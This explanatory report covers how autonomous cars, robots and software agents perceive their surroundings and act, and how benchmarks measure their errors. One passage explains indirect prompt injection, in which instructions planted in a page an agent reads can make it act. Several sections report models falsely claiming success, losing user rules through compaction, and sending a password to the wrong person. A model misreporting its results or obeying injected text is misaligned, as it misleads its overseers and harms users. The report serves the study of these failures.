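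The arithmetic also works only if both sensors have measured the same object. If the readings were 20 and 35 metres, the formula would put a car at 32 metres, again with a standard deviation of 0.9, where there may be nothing. The gap between the readings is nearly seven times what their errors would normally produce, so the sensors have probably detected two different objects or one of them has failed. Fusion software therefore has to match readings to objects before it averages them, and sometimes it should choose one reading instead of averaging. Brooks mentions research on pigeons, which have more than four independent ways of finding direction and seem to rely mainly on one, depending on conditions.

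### From detection to braking

A traditional driving system turns the fused data into movement in stages. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 43 kilometres an hour, and a person is standing at the kerb 30 metres ahead.

*Detection* finds an object and draws a box around it. The software reports the object only if its confidence in the detection passes a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the car brakes for shadows, but raising it too far may cause the car to miss the person. *Classification* labels the box as a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or something else. If this stage passes on only its most likely label, the rest of the system doesn't receive the information that there is a 40% chance the person is about to mount a bicycle.

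*Tracking* links the boxes from one moment to the next and works out the person's speed. If each position has an error of 10 centimetres, two positions a tenth of a second apart give a speed with an error of about 1.4 metres per second. That is about walking pace, so the tracker can't yet distinguish a person standing from one walking. Two positions a full second apart reduce the error to 0.14 metres per second, but the car has covered 12 metres by then. It needs another 12 metres to stop when braking at 6 metres per second squared, so it must start braking within a second and a half of detection. The tracker also loses an object's history if it starts a new track whenever the software reclassifies the object, as happened before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018.

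*Prediction* assigns probabilities to what the person might do, such as 80% for waiting and 20% for stepping out. *Planning* compares possible paths for the car by their risk, legality, comfort and progress. As in the tiger problem, a wrong guess would do so much harm that the car should slow down even though the person will probably wait. *Control* turns the chosen path into steering and braking, and corrects the car when it drifts off course, such as on a wet road. It corrects only departures from the path, so if detection missed the person, it will keep the car precisely on a dangerous path.

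### End-to-end driving

An *end-to-end* system replaces most of these stages with a single neural network trained to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, has built one for research, called EMMA. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* explains that EMMA takes in images, a command such as "turn left" and a text description of the car's recent motion. A model based on Google's Gemini then produces waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next.

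An end-to-end network can use information that a system with separate stages might discard. For example, if the prediction stage receives only a pedestrian's bounding box and speed, it can't take into account that the pedestrian glanced towards the road. Engineers can also train the whole network to drive well, instead of tuning each stage to its own goal.

Failures are harder to diagnose in a pure end-to-end network than in a pipeline. If the car drives at a pedestrian, a pipeline's records show whether it missed the person or detected them and predicted that they would wait. An end-to-end network may contain those estimates somewhere among millions of numbers, but nobody has labelled them, so investigators struggle to tell whether the car misread the scene or made a bad choice. Engineers can help by training the network to also list the objects it has detected, but the list can be correct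 while the steering depends on something else.

Waymo's vehicles use one large model that combines learned internal data with an explicit list of objects, their attributes and elements of the road, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo says this list lets it check the system's output while the car is driving. Such a check could, for example, reject a path that runs through a listed pedestrian. But if it relied on the same list as the planner, it would not reject a path through a pedestrian the sensors had missed.

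A Waymo executive told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo competes with companies that build such systems, so the statement is weak evidence without a comparison of failure rates. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the two companies' designs differ less than their rivalry suggests.

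Waymo also divides its model by speed. A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and a slower *vision-language model*, which processes images and text together, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo (2026) calls the pairing "thinking fast and slow". Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gave Understanding AI the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car. At 12 metres per second, a car travels 1.2 metres for every tenth of a second it takes to react. Waymo's diagram shows both components feeding a decoder that produces driving actions and predicts what other road users will do. The diagram does not show which component prevails when they conflict, for example when the encoder detects a clear lane but the slower model detects a flood.

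### Robots that take written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* applies the end-to-end idea to robots. It takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. A vision network cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns those into lists of numbers too. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then relates all these lists to one another, which lets the model connect "the red mug" with the patches that show a red mug. This matching of words to objects is called *grounding*. If it fails, the arm may pick up the wrong object even if it moves accurately.

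Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) represented a robot arm's movements as text. It divided the range of each component of a movement, such as the distance to move left or right, into 256 steps and output a step number for each component. If the range is 10 centimetres, a step is about 0.4 millimetres. Because actions were tokens, just as words were, the developers could train one model on both robot recordings and web data, and the robot could respond to objects that appeared only in the web data. But the model had to generate its tokens one at a time, and the largest version managed only one to three actions a second.

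Many later systems output continuous numbers. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0, which starts from random values and refines them over ten steps into a sequence of 50 movements. This method, called *flow matching*, suits smooth actions such as folding cloth. At 50 movements a second, the sequence lasts one second. If the robot carries out half of it before taking another picture, it acts on an old observation for half a second. π0.5, the 2025 successor, first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movements for it.

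Other developers separate reasoning from movement more sharply, much as the three-layer robots of the 1990s did, because a large model needs time for each answer and a hand closing on a glass has to adjust constantly. The humanoid-robot company Figure says that in its Helix system (2025), a vision-language model updates seven to nine times a second and guides a much smaller network that sends movement commands 200 times a second. The small network also receives the camera images, so it can correct a grip by itself, but its information about what to grip may be an eighth of a second old or more. Helix 02, from January 2026, adds a third network that controls balance a thousand times a second. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025), the vision-language model runs 10 times a second and the movement network 120 times.

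Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) uses a separate reasoning model that plans a task and passes instructions to the movement model in ordinary language. Engineers can read those instructions afterwards and see some of what end-to-end training hides. The arrangement doesn't protect against mistakes by the reasoning model. If that model mistakes a glass bottle for plastic, the arm will put the bottle in the wrong bin.

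### A language model in charge of a simulated robot

Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) tested in *From Language to Action* whether a general-purpose language model could do the reasoning part of this work. They class π0 and similar models as reactive systems that cannot deliberate, though this description fits π0.5 less well. They suggest that such models could one day carry out plans made by a language model.

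The robot, an arm on a wheeled base, worked in a simulated kitchen and living room. The language model controlled it through tool calls to look around, move, grab and place, and could also write notes and search reports of its earlier runs. The "look around" tool returned the objects and their positions as text, taken straight from the simulator rather than from a camera. A grab succeeded if the arm came close enough. This setup made perception and grip artificially easy, so the experiment tested planning and keeping track of a situation.

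In the first task, the robot had to put a mug, a box and a cube on a shelf. If it succeeded, it moved on to the second task, swapping the mug and the cube, which required putting one of them somewhere temporarily. Every run started from the same arrangement. Shaji and colleagues counted a success only if the simulator confirmed the result.

| Model | Putting three objects away | Swapping two objects |
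|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% of 84 runs | 44.4% of 81 runs |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% of 18 runs | 100% of 16 runs |
| Qwen3 Coder | 80% of 400 runs | 66.2% of 320 runs |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% of 311 runs | 75.5% of 306 runs |

All four models date from 2025, and the researchers ran Qwen and DeepSeek in compressed versions that may have performed worse than the originals. Claude succeeded in all 16 of its runs, but with so few runs its true failure rate could still be up to about 17%. Claude also took 30 to 150 seconds to answer each request, which, like the minutes-long cycles that Brooks criticised, is too slow for a robot that has to react.

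The models were poor at recognising failure. DeepSeek reported success in every run, including the roughly 75 in which it had not swapped the objects, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen also overestimated their results. Some runs failed because the model concluded that it had already done the job and did not start. The language model's own text was the only record of the state, whereas Shakey's programs updated a written model that engineers could inspect.

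These false beliefs could also outlast a run, because the system labelled each stored report with the model's opinion of whether it had succeeded. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly as reports accumulated, while Qwen got slightly worse at swapping. Shaji and colleagues suspect that mislabelled reports caused the decline, though they call the overall effect of memory inconclusive. They recommend that something other than the model, such as a person or a separate checking program, verify success before a report goes into memory.

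They trace another group of failures to missing knowledge of *affordances*, or what one can do with an object. The first task was to put "all the objects" away on the shelf, and many of the models tried to pick up the television. The simulator blocked the attempt and the tool reported a failure, but the models carried on with the smaller objects and the task didn't fail as a result. A robot in a real living room would have no simulator to stop it. It is also debatable whether missing knowledge was the problem, because the instruction was underspecified and a television is an object. A person would have known that nobody keeps a television on a kitchen shelf, but that depends as much on understanding the user's intent as on knowing about televisions.

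### The missing failure rates

Most accounts of how robots work have nothing like Shaji and colleagues' table. The Shakey report describes the expected results of its experiments. Brooks complained that robotics and AI proceeded by demonstration, with no control experiments and very little quantitative data, but his own evidence in 1986 was a few hours of a robot wandering. Companies have further reasons to be selective about what they report. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) presents Waymo's 2025 account of its design as an attempt to win trust after its cars were involved in the deaths of pets.

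Waymo publishes crash rates for its whole fleet, but these don't separate objects that the car missed from objects that it detected and misjudged. They also don't show how often the sensors fail together, which a design's safety can depend on heavily. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the cameras miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the lidar also misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in a million encounters. If 5% of the cameras' misses come from conditions that make the lidar miss the person too, such as dense fog, both fail about once in 20,000 encounters, or 50 times as often. The system's block diagram is the same in both cases. To find out which figure is closer, engineers would have to log the encounters in which one sensor caught what the other missed, and use a source outside the car to look for people whom neither sensor detected.

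## How software agents use APIs, files and screens

A software agent receives its observations from the harness as text and images, not from physical sensors. It can still be wrong about its surroundings, for example when a file listing is out of date or an error message never reaches the model.

### Reasoning between actions

Many current agents follow a pattern from *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reason" and "act". Earlier methods had a model either write out its reasoning without consulting any outside source, or choose actions without writing any reasoning. ReAct alternates the two. At each step, the agent can either take an action that affects its environment or write any text.

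ReAct uses the word "thought" for a step that adds text to the model's record but changes nothing outside the model. The model reads this record at its next step. An agent looking for a mug in a simulated kitchen might write that the first cupboard was empty and that it should try the sink next, then go to the sink and read a description of what is there. The thought can help the agent keep track of its search. But if the mug was at the back of the cupboard, the false statement that the cupboard was empty stays in the record with the real observations.

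The original ReAct method used worked examples in the prompt to teach models to alternate reasoning and action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that this alternation improved performance. In AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the study traced the gains to how closely the examples resembled the task, and found that even replacing words with synonyms could affect the results. Developers now train models to use tools, so the finding may not apply to current agents, but it is still a reason to doubt that a thought written before an action caused that action.

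### One tool call from start to finish

A *tool call* is a structured request from a language model. Surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result as text or an image. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, either the developer's harness or Anthropic's servers execute the call.

Suppose a user tells an office assistant to order ten boxes of printer paper if fewer than five are left. The tools here are invented, but the format is Anthropic's. The harness sends the model the user's message and a description of each tool, including this one:

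```json
{
  "name": "get_stock",
  "description": "Returns the number of boxes of an item in the supply room.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "item": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["item"]
  }
}
```

The model never receives the code behind the tool. If the building has two supply rooms and the tool counts only one, the model has no way of knowing that unless the description mentions it. The model responds with a request:

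```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_01",
  "name": "get_stock",
  "input": { "item": "printer paper" }
}
```

The response also carries a stop reason, "tool_use", which signals to the harness that the model is waiting for a result. The harness finds the function called `get_stock`, runs it with "printer paper" as the input, and returns the answer under the same identifier:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
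  "tool_use_id": "call_01",
  "content": "3 boxes"
}
```

The harness then sends the model the whole conversation again with this result at the end. Three is fewer than five, so the model calls a second tool, `place_order`, for ten boxes. The harness returns an order number, the model tells the user that the paper is on its way, and the stop reason changes to "end_turn".

The loop also ends if the model reaches its length limit or refuses to continue, and each case has its own stop reason. A harness that treated every stop as completion could report the job as finished when the model had reached its length limit before placing the order.

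### Errors, empty results and old results

If the stock database is down, the harness can return the error message with the `is_error` flag set to true. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives a similar example with a weather service, in which the model tells the user that the service is unavailable. But programmers often write functions that catch an error and return a default value. If `get_stock` returns "0 boxes" whenever the database fails, the model mistakes the error for a lack of paper and orders more.

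An error from `place_order` is riskier. If the connection times out just after the supplier accepts the order, the model may conclude that no order exists and place a second one, so twenty boxes arrive. The agent should look for an existing order before trying again. Retrying is harmless when the tool rejected the request because a required input was missing, since no order went through. Anthropic says Claude retries such requests two or three times with corrections. Errors can also look like success, as when a script prints "finished" on its last line although an earlier step failed.

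Empty results are ambiguous because their meaning depends on the tool. Anthropic's format allows a result with no content. After a command to rename a file, an empty result normally means that the command worked, while after a search it normally means that nothing matched. An empty reply from `get_stock` could mean that there is no paper, which would justify an order. It could also mean that the database lists the item as "A4 white" or that the agent lacks permission to read the record, neither of which would justify one.

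A stale result is the hardest to notice because it looks exactly like a fresh one. The reply "3 boxes" might come from last night's count, before a delivery of twenty this morning. An agent that places an order and then checks a cached list of open orders will also miss the new order, and may place it again. A tool can reduce the problem by including the time of the count, if the model also has the current time.

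### The Model Context Protocol

Developers used to write a separate connection between each application and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives them a common format. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A *server* is a program that offers tools, such as access to the supply-room database, and a *client* is the part of the harness that connects to it.

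The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, which the client passes to the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs. The server can return text, images, audio, links or structured data. It can also specify the structured data's format in advance, such as a whole number of boxes and a time. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires the server to follow that format and recommends that the client check the data against it. This check would catch an empty reply where a number is required, but not an incorrect number.

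MCP separates two kinds of error. An execution error, such as a failed database query or a date in the wrong format, comes back as a tool result, and clients should show it to the model. A protocol error is a problem with the request itself, such as naming a tool that doesn't exist, and clients may keep it from the model. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, which documents MCP's TypeScript software, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". If the harness puts nothing in the error's place, the model misses an observation and gets no sign that anything is missing.

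Under a change proposed in 2025, invalid inputs now count as the first kind of error, so that the model can correct them. In the specification's example, a server rejects a departure date because it is not in the future, and includes today's date in the error message. The model can then correct both the request and the wrong assumption about today's date that led to the error.

The July 2026 version also lets servers state how long a client may reuse the lists and documents it reads from them. In one example, a list of tools stays valid for five minutes. The specification's sample results for tool calls include no such hint, so the author of a tool that reports stock levels would have to add the time of the count.

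The same version removed sessions, which had let a server connect one request with the next. A server that manages a shopping basket now returns an identifier when it creates the basket, and the model must include it in every later call. The project's developers found this better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. But if the model confuses two baskets' identifiers, the server adds the paper to the wrong basket and reports success.

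### Starting without a user's message

In the examples so far, a user's message starts the loop, but a timer or an event can start it too. With a timer, the harness at set times sends the model a stored instruction, such as "check the paper every morning and order ten boxes if fewer than five are left". The instruction may be months old, and there may be nobody around to answer a question about it.

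A scheduled agent can also misread the effects of its own earlier runs. Suppose it orders paper on Monday and delivery takes two days. On Tuesday the supply room still holds three boxes, so if the new run has no memory of Monday's order, the agent orders ten more. The stock count is correct both times, but the agent also needs the list of open orders to interpret it.

Events let an agent respond to changes without repeatedly checking for them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client opens a stream to a server and lists the changes it should be notified of. The server confirms which of them it will report, leaving out any it does not support. When a file changes, the server sends a notice containing the file's address. The notice in the specification's example does not include the new contents, so the client has to fetch them. The harness determines whether to call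 the model in response.

An agent that receives no notifications can't safely assume that nothing has changed. According to its documentation, the Model Context Protocol's Python software does not store events for disconnected clients. Its servers also match addresses exactly, so a client subscribed to a project board isn't notified when a task within that board changes. After any interruption, the client has to reconnect and read everything again.

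The project is still building this part of the Model Context Protocol. Its August 2026 roadmap includes plans for *webhooks*, messages that a server sends to an address the client has registered, so that neither has to hold a connection open. By early October, the protocol's site listed an extension for events as final.

### Reading a screen and clicking on it

Many programs have no API that an agent can use, so the agent has to work through the same windows and buttons as a person. The harness can describe the screen to the model in three ways.

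An agent can read a web page as text. The page's code lists its elements, and the browser uses this code to build an *accessibility tree*, a shorter description meant for screen readers. The tree might list a button named "Place order" and a ticked box named "Express delivery". It may leave out charts, maps and other content that the page draws as a picture, and a button with only an icon may have no name. The tree also may not show that a pop-up window covers a button. The full code has more detail, but it can be very long and can include text that the page hides from human readers.

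A screenshot shows roughly what a person would see, including charts and pop-ups. It leaves out anything further down the page or inside a closed menu, and it usually doesn't show where a link leads. It also records a single moment, so if a banner loads a second later and pushes the page down, "Cancel order" may be where "Place order" was.

The third way combines the two. The harness can take a screenshot, draw a numbered box around each element it finds in the tree, and send the model the picture with a matching list. The model can then use the picture for layout and the list for names. An element missing from the tree gets no number, even if it is visible in the screenshot. If the page changes between the screenshot and the reading of the tree, a number can point to the wrong element.

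In Anthropic's tool format, a tool that controls a whole desktop can return only text and images, while a browser tool can also return a block of data about the browser's state.

To click, the agent has to ground its plan, which means choosing the right element and then locating it. If the model has a tree or numbered boxes, it names the element and the harness looks up the position. Choosing is the harder part if a page has twelve "Delete" buttons, one for each table row. If the model has only a screenshot, it has to output the position itself, in pixels from the left and top edges.

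Scaling can turn a small error into a missed click. Suppose a screen is 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, and the harness halves both dimensions of the screenshot before sending it to the model. The model locates the centre of a button at (640, 410), so the harness doubles both numbers and clicks at (1280, 820). If the model's estimate is 7 pixels too low in the smaller picture, the click lands 14 pixels too low on the screen. A button 24 pixels high extends only 12 pixels below its centre, so the click misses and may hit whatever is below the button.

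If the harness then returns "clicked at (1280, 834)", the agent knows where the mouse clicked but not what happened to the order. It needs a new screenshot or an updated tree to find out. Experiments on reading the environment have measured how often current models get such clicks right.

### The context window as the agent's picture of the world

The *context window* is the text and images a model can use at one step. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on long agent runs, calls this content the agent's working state because it includes the agent's observations, constraints, partial progress and unfinished goals. A file on the agent's computer can affect the model's next decision only if some of its content, or a reference to it, is in the window.

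The window normally begins with the developer's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, and descriptions of the tools. The user's message comes next, followed by the model's requests and their results in the order they occur. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads project instructions, saved memories and the names of tools before the user types anything. Some of this never appears on the user's screen, so a user can easily misjudge what information the agent has.

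Old observations stay in the context window after they stop being true. If an agent reads a file at step 3 and a colleague edits it at step 10, the window still contains the earlier version, and nothing marks it as outdated. If the agent then reads the file again, the window contains both versions, and the model has to rely on the later one.

The window also has no firm boundary between data and instructions. In Anthropic's format, the harness returns tool results in a message with the role "user", the same role that carries the person's requests. A label marks these blocks as tool results, and developers train models to treat them differently, but the model processes everything in the window as one sequence. If a web page contains "cancel all open orders", only the model's training and the checks in the harness keep the model from acting on those words. Attackers exploit this by placing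 instructions in material an agent reads, a technique called *indirect prompt injection*.

Tool descriptions carry a similar risk because they come from whoever runs the server. The MCP specification requires clients to distrust a server's claims about how its tools behave, such as that a tool only reads data, unless they trust the server.

### What compaction can lose

Long runs eventually produce more text than the context window can hold. *Compaction* replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary, usually written by a language model. Many systems do this well before the window is full because models tend to use information less reliably as the context grows.

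The summary then replaces the text it covers. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can keep the most recent exchanges word for word and write their own instructions for the summary if the default one drops something the agent needs later. Without such measures, an agent may lose its recent findings. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes coding agents that have to rediscover theirs because the summary compressed them along with everything else.

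In Claude Code, how likely a rule is to survive compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary, depends on where the user wrote it. The program reloads the project's main instruction file afterwards, but a rule attached to a particular folder is summarised with the rest of the conversation. The program also rereads up to five of the most recently modified files, but returns only the location of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. An agent that relied on a long, unchanged specification would therefore have to recognise that it needed the file and open it again.

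*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, of three rules, about one on average was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped limits such as "don't touch this folder" and instructions on how to work far more often than requests for features. Yet for models with million-token context windows, task scores barely changed when the researchers forced compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

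The two findings are compatible if the tests mainly check whether the agent built what the user asked for. An agent could forget to stay out of a folder, change files in it and still get full marks. Forgetting a rule doesn't mean the agent broke it, though, because many tasks never give it occasion to. The study also tested saving the full history to a file before each compaction, but no strategy, including this one, consistently beat an ordinary summary. A saved history may help little because an agent that has forgotten a rule has no particular reason to search for it.

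An agent can also disregard a rule that is still in its context window. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that compaction deletes from rules that lose their influence as the context grows. Repeating a rule near the end of the window might help it keep its influence. To preserve a rule through compaction, the harness has to store it outside the conversation and put it back after each summary.

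Summaries can add false information as well as lose true information. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. The summarising model may therefore invent a plan, which the agent cannot later distinguish from a fact established by the environment. For example, "use the supplier's express service" might be the user's instruction or the summariser's idea. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original history and removing unsupported ones before the agent reads the summary. The household robot in Shaji and colleagues' experiment similarly stored its own mistaken reports of success as memories.

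### Checking that an action worked

The most direct check is for the agent to read back what it has just written. After calling `place_order`, the agent can request the order by its number and compare the item, quantity and address with what it intended. Suppose 2% of writes fail without an error. Over 50 writes, the chance of at least one hidden failure is about 64%. If reading back catches 90% of these failures, the chance of at least one going unnoticed falls to about 10%. These checks require up to 50 extra calls.

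The check has to use a source that reflects the write. A cached page may show the old data, and a tool that repeats the agent's own request as confirmation doesn't show what the supplier stored. Reading back also can't detect that the agent misunderstood the user. If the user wanted A3 paper and the agent ordered A4, the record will still match the agent's plan.

In a *dry run*, a tool reports what a command would change before the agent runs it for real. An agent about to clear out a folder can then find that the command would affect 212 files when it expected 12. The report is accurate only while the files stay the same, and an agent that misunderstands the folder's purpose may see nothing wrong with the list.

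*Typed errors* sort failures into named categories, such as "no such item", "permission denied" and "outcome unknown", so that the model and the harness can handle each one differently. They would remove much of the ambiguity in the paper example. Calls with wrong arguments made up about half of the failures in Turing's analysis. Strict input checks would also stop some of these calls, but not those where a valid argument refers to the wrong record.

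The harness can require a person's approval for actions that the agent cannot undo. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before running it. An application can ignore both recommendations and still follow the standard. A server can also pause a call to ask the user for confirmation, and since the July 2026 version it no longer needs a constantly open connection to do so. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, plans to ask for confirmation this way before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

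Approval works only if the person can tell what they are approving. A user who sees "Run the cleanup script?" may not know what the script will delete, whereas "Delete 212 files from the shared tax folder?" might show them that the agent has the wrong folder. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them, which is a reason to ask only when an action could cause serious loss or can't be undone.

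Little is known about how much these measures help. The MCP specification and Anthropic's guides to tool use recommend several of them without giving failure rates. Researchers could measure the benefit of reading back by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the check, making a known share of writes fail silently, and counting how many of those failures the agent reports.

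## Experiments on reading the environment

Researchers test whether agents read their observations correctly by building environments whose true state is known and comparing that state with what the agents do. WebArena, released in 2023, was an early test of this kind for language-model agents. It set them tasks on working imitations of everyday websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. When prompted to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 marked 54.9% of the feasible tasks as impossible. It also repeated searches it had already entered.

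Such errors are just as hard to interpret in later experiments as in those with GPT-4, which is long obsolete. An agent that gives up on a feasible task may have missed a link on the page, or it may have read the page correctly and taken the instruction as encouragement to stop.

### Long tasks on a desktop

Agents now do well on short tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version of OSWorld, a desktop test whose median task takes a person about two minutes. The test's successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, finding the right amounts in receipts and bank records, and reacting to an email that arrives partway through. The agent works from screenshots and can ask questions of a simulated user, played by a language model. Scoring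 software compares the final state with about 27 checkpoints per task.

The best agent in the June 2026 paper, Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial-credit score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that full completion counts a task only if its final score is 1, while partial credit averages the scores of all 108 tasks, finished or not. The comparable partial-credit score for Opus 4.8 is 54.8%.

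One also cannot work out Astra's full-completion rate from its partial score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned almost the same partial credit, 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. With 27 checkpoints per task, even an agent that passed each one 97% of the time would complete only about 44% of tasks if its misses were independent.

Partial scores are also comparable only if the test conditions match. *LongHorizon-Harness* gave its agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard, and replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a Qwen model as both the simulated user and the judge for items that software can't check. In the original study, just letting Opus 4.7 send several actions at once raised its completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%.

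Most failures in *OSWorld 2.0* had causes other than an inability to click or write code. On a travel site, the agent correctly located the close button of a moving pop-up in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and the agent carried on under the old rules. In the expense task, agents found the right details but lost some of them before submitting the claim. The pop-up failure was a problem of speed and the expense failure was a problem of memory, so only the purchasing task clearly shows an agent failing to take in an observation that was available to it.

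A low score on tasks with changing rules doesn't prove that the changes caused the failures, since an agent may go wrong before it reaches them. The researchers therefore examined runs from three models and noted whether the agent handled the difficulty, was blocked by it or never reached it. Agents did worst where they had to infer or keep track of facts that the instructions left out. This method is better than comparing scores, but only ten of the tasks changed the facts partway through and only six had a moving screen.

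### What counts as a perception error

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) sorts such errors more formally, dividing agent hallucinations into five types: reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. A *perception hallucination* occurs when the internal observation an agent forms from outside information differs significantly from the actual environment. The survey gives two causes. A sensor may malfunction, as when a camera lens distorts the image, or the model may encode a good signal badly, for example by losing small details or neglecting an image in favour of the text beside it.

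The definition covers both wrong observations and misinterpretations of correct ones, though a new lens would fix only the wrong observations. It also fits poorly with the survey's general description of agent hallucinations as errors that often arise within the agent's own processes, since errors caused by a faulty lens arise outside them.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how often models invent or misread observations in *MIRAGE-Bench*. They ran agents on six existing benchmarks, found moments that tended to produce hallucinations, and saved the agent's full context at each one. They kept only the snapshots that contained enough evidence for a correct decision. Each tested model then chose one next action from each snapshot, and another model, o4-mini, judged whether that action was faithful to the evidence.

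In one case, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but its click was faulty. The page still showed the chat with Mike, but the agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

The agent's belief about the page was false, so this could be a perception hallucination. It also fits the survey's definition of an execution hallucination, in which an agent claims to have completed a step it has not. The model received the correct page, but it may have encoded the text badly, or it may have relied on its expectation and never used the text. A benchmark that scores actions can't distinguish these two causes, and the agent's written reasoning is only a partial guide to which one occurred.

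When an earlier action did not have the expected effect, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models. When the user's goal was impossible, GPT-4o hallucinated its next action 59.3% of the time. Models given impossible goals sometimes tried to click buttons that were not on the page, the opposite error to GPT-4's tendency in WebArena to give up on feasible tasks. Most models hallucinated in about 2% or fewer of the cases with pop-ups, perhaps because the pop-ups appeared as text. Zhang and colleagues note that agents working from images were easily distracted in earlier studies.

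These figures don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because the researchers chose moments when failure was likely. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and o4-mini agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of 160 sampled cases.

### Reading, remembering and predicting

An experimenter can learn more about the cause of an error by asking the model questions about its situation. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluWorld*, using environments where a program can work out most of the answers, including small grid worlds with fires and floods, chess positions, and records of software work in a Linux terminal. They gave models the observations and asked several kinds of question. Perception questions ask for something stated in the current observation, and memory questions require the model to track facts across earlier observations. Causal questions ask what led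 to an event or what an action will do. Uncertainty questions test whether the model recognises that the evidence is insufficient.

The table gives error rates for two models that reasoned before answering.

| Type of question | Grid: GPT-5.5 | Grid: Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal: GPT-5.5 | Terminal: Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
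| Causal | 25.3% | 25.2% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | 3.4% | 23.1% | 39.4% |

GPT-5.5 almost never misread a fact it was shown. Its weak point was predicting the results of actions in the grids and recognizing the limits of the evidence in the terminal, where it gave definite answers to nearly a quarter of the questions that tested this. An agent that makes this mistake during a task may invent a fact to fill a gap in its observations and then act on it. The terminal questions were deliberately hard, so the error rate on typical questions would probably be lower.

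"Perception" here means reading text, so the results are only weak evidence about how agents read screenshots. The layout of the text also affected accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was wrong 18.8% of the time when it received the grid as a list of objects and 39.5% of the time when it received a map drawn in characters. More reasoning did not always help. In the grids, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's perception errors from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its causal errors from 19.7% to 24.0%. In the terminal, Sonnet improved on every type of question with more reasoning.

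The terminal questions were also about runs by another agent, GPT-4o-mini. A model that answers correctly about another agent's run may still judge the same evidence differently while working on its own task.

In one grid level, Opus 4.6 made more errors when an accurate notice board explained the rules (42.0%) than when there was no board (28.4%). Liu and colleagues suggest that written rules can disrupt the model's reasoning about causes. If so, giving an agent additional, correct information will not always help it.

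### A robot that did worse with exact information

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found a similar effect with a physical robot. They had OpenAI's o1 control a robot arm facing a *lockbox*, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts on a wooden panel. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The model had to infer these dependencies from which moves worked. It succeeded if it moved one particular part within 20 actions.

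The researchers varied only what o1 observed before each action: a colour photograph in ten runs, a photograph with depth measurements in another ten, and an exact written description of each part's position in the last ten. o1 solved the puzzle in eight runs out of ten with every type of observation. It was slower with the exact description, taking up to 15 actions, whereas all eight successes with photographs came within 11. A simple strategy modelled on human problem-solving succeeded every time using the same description, which shows that the description was good enough to solve the puzzle.

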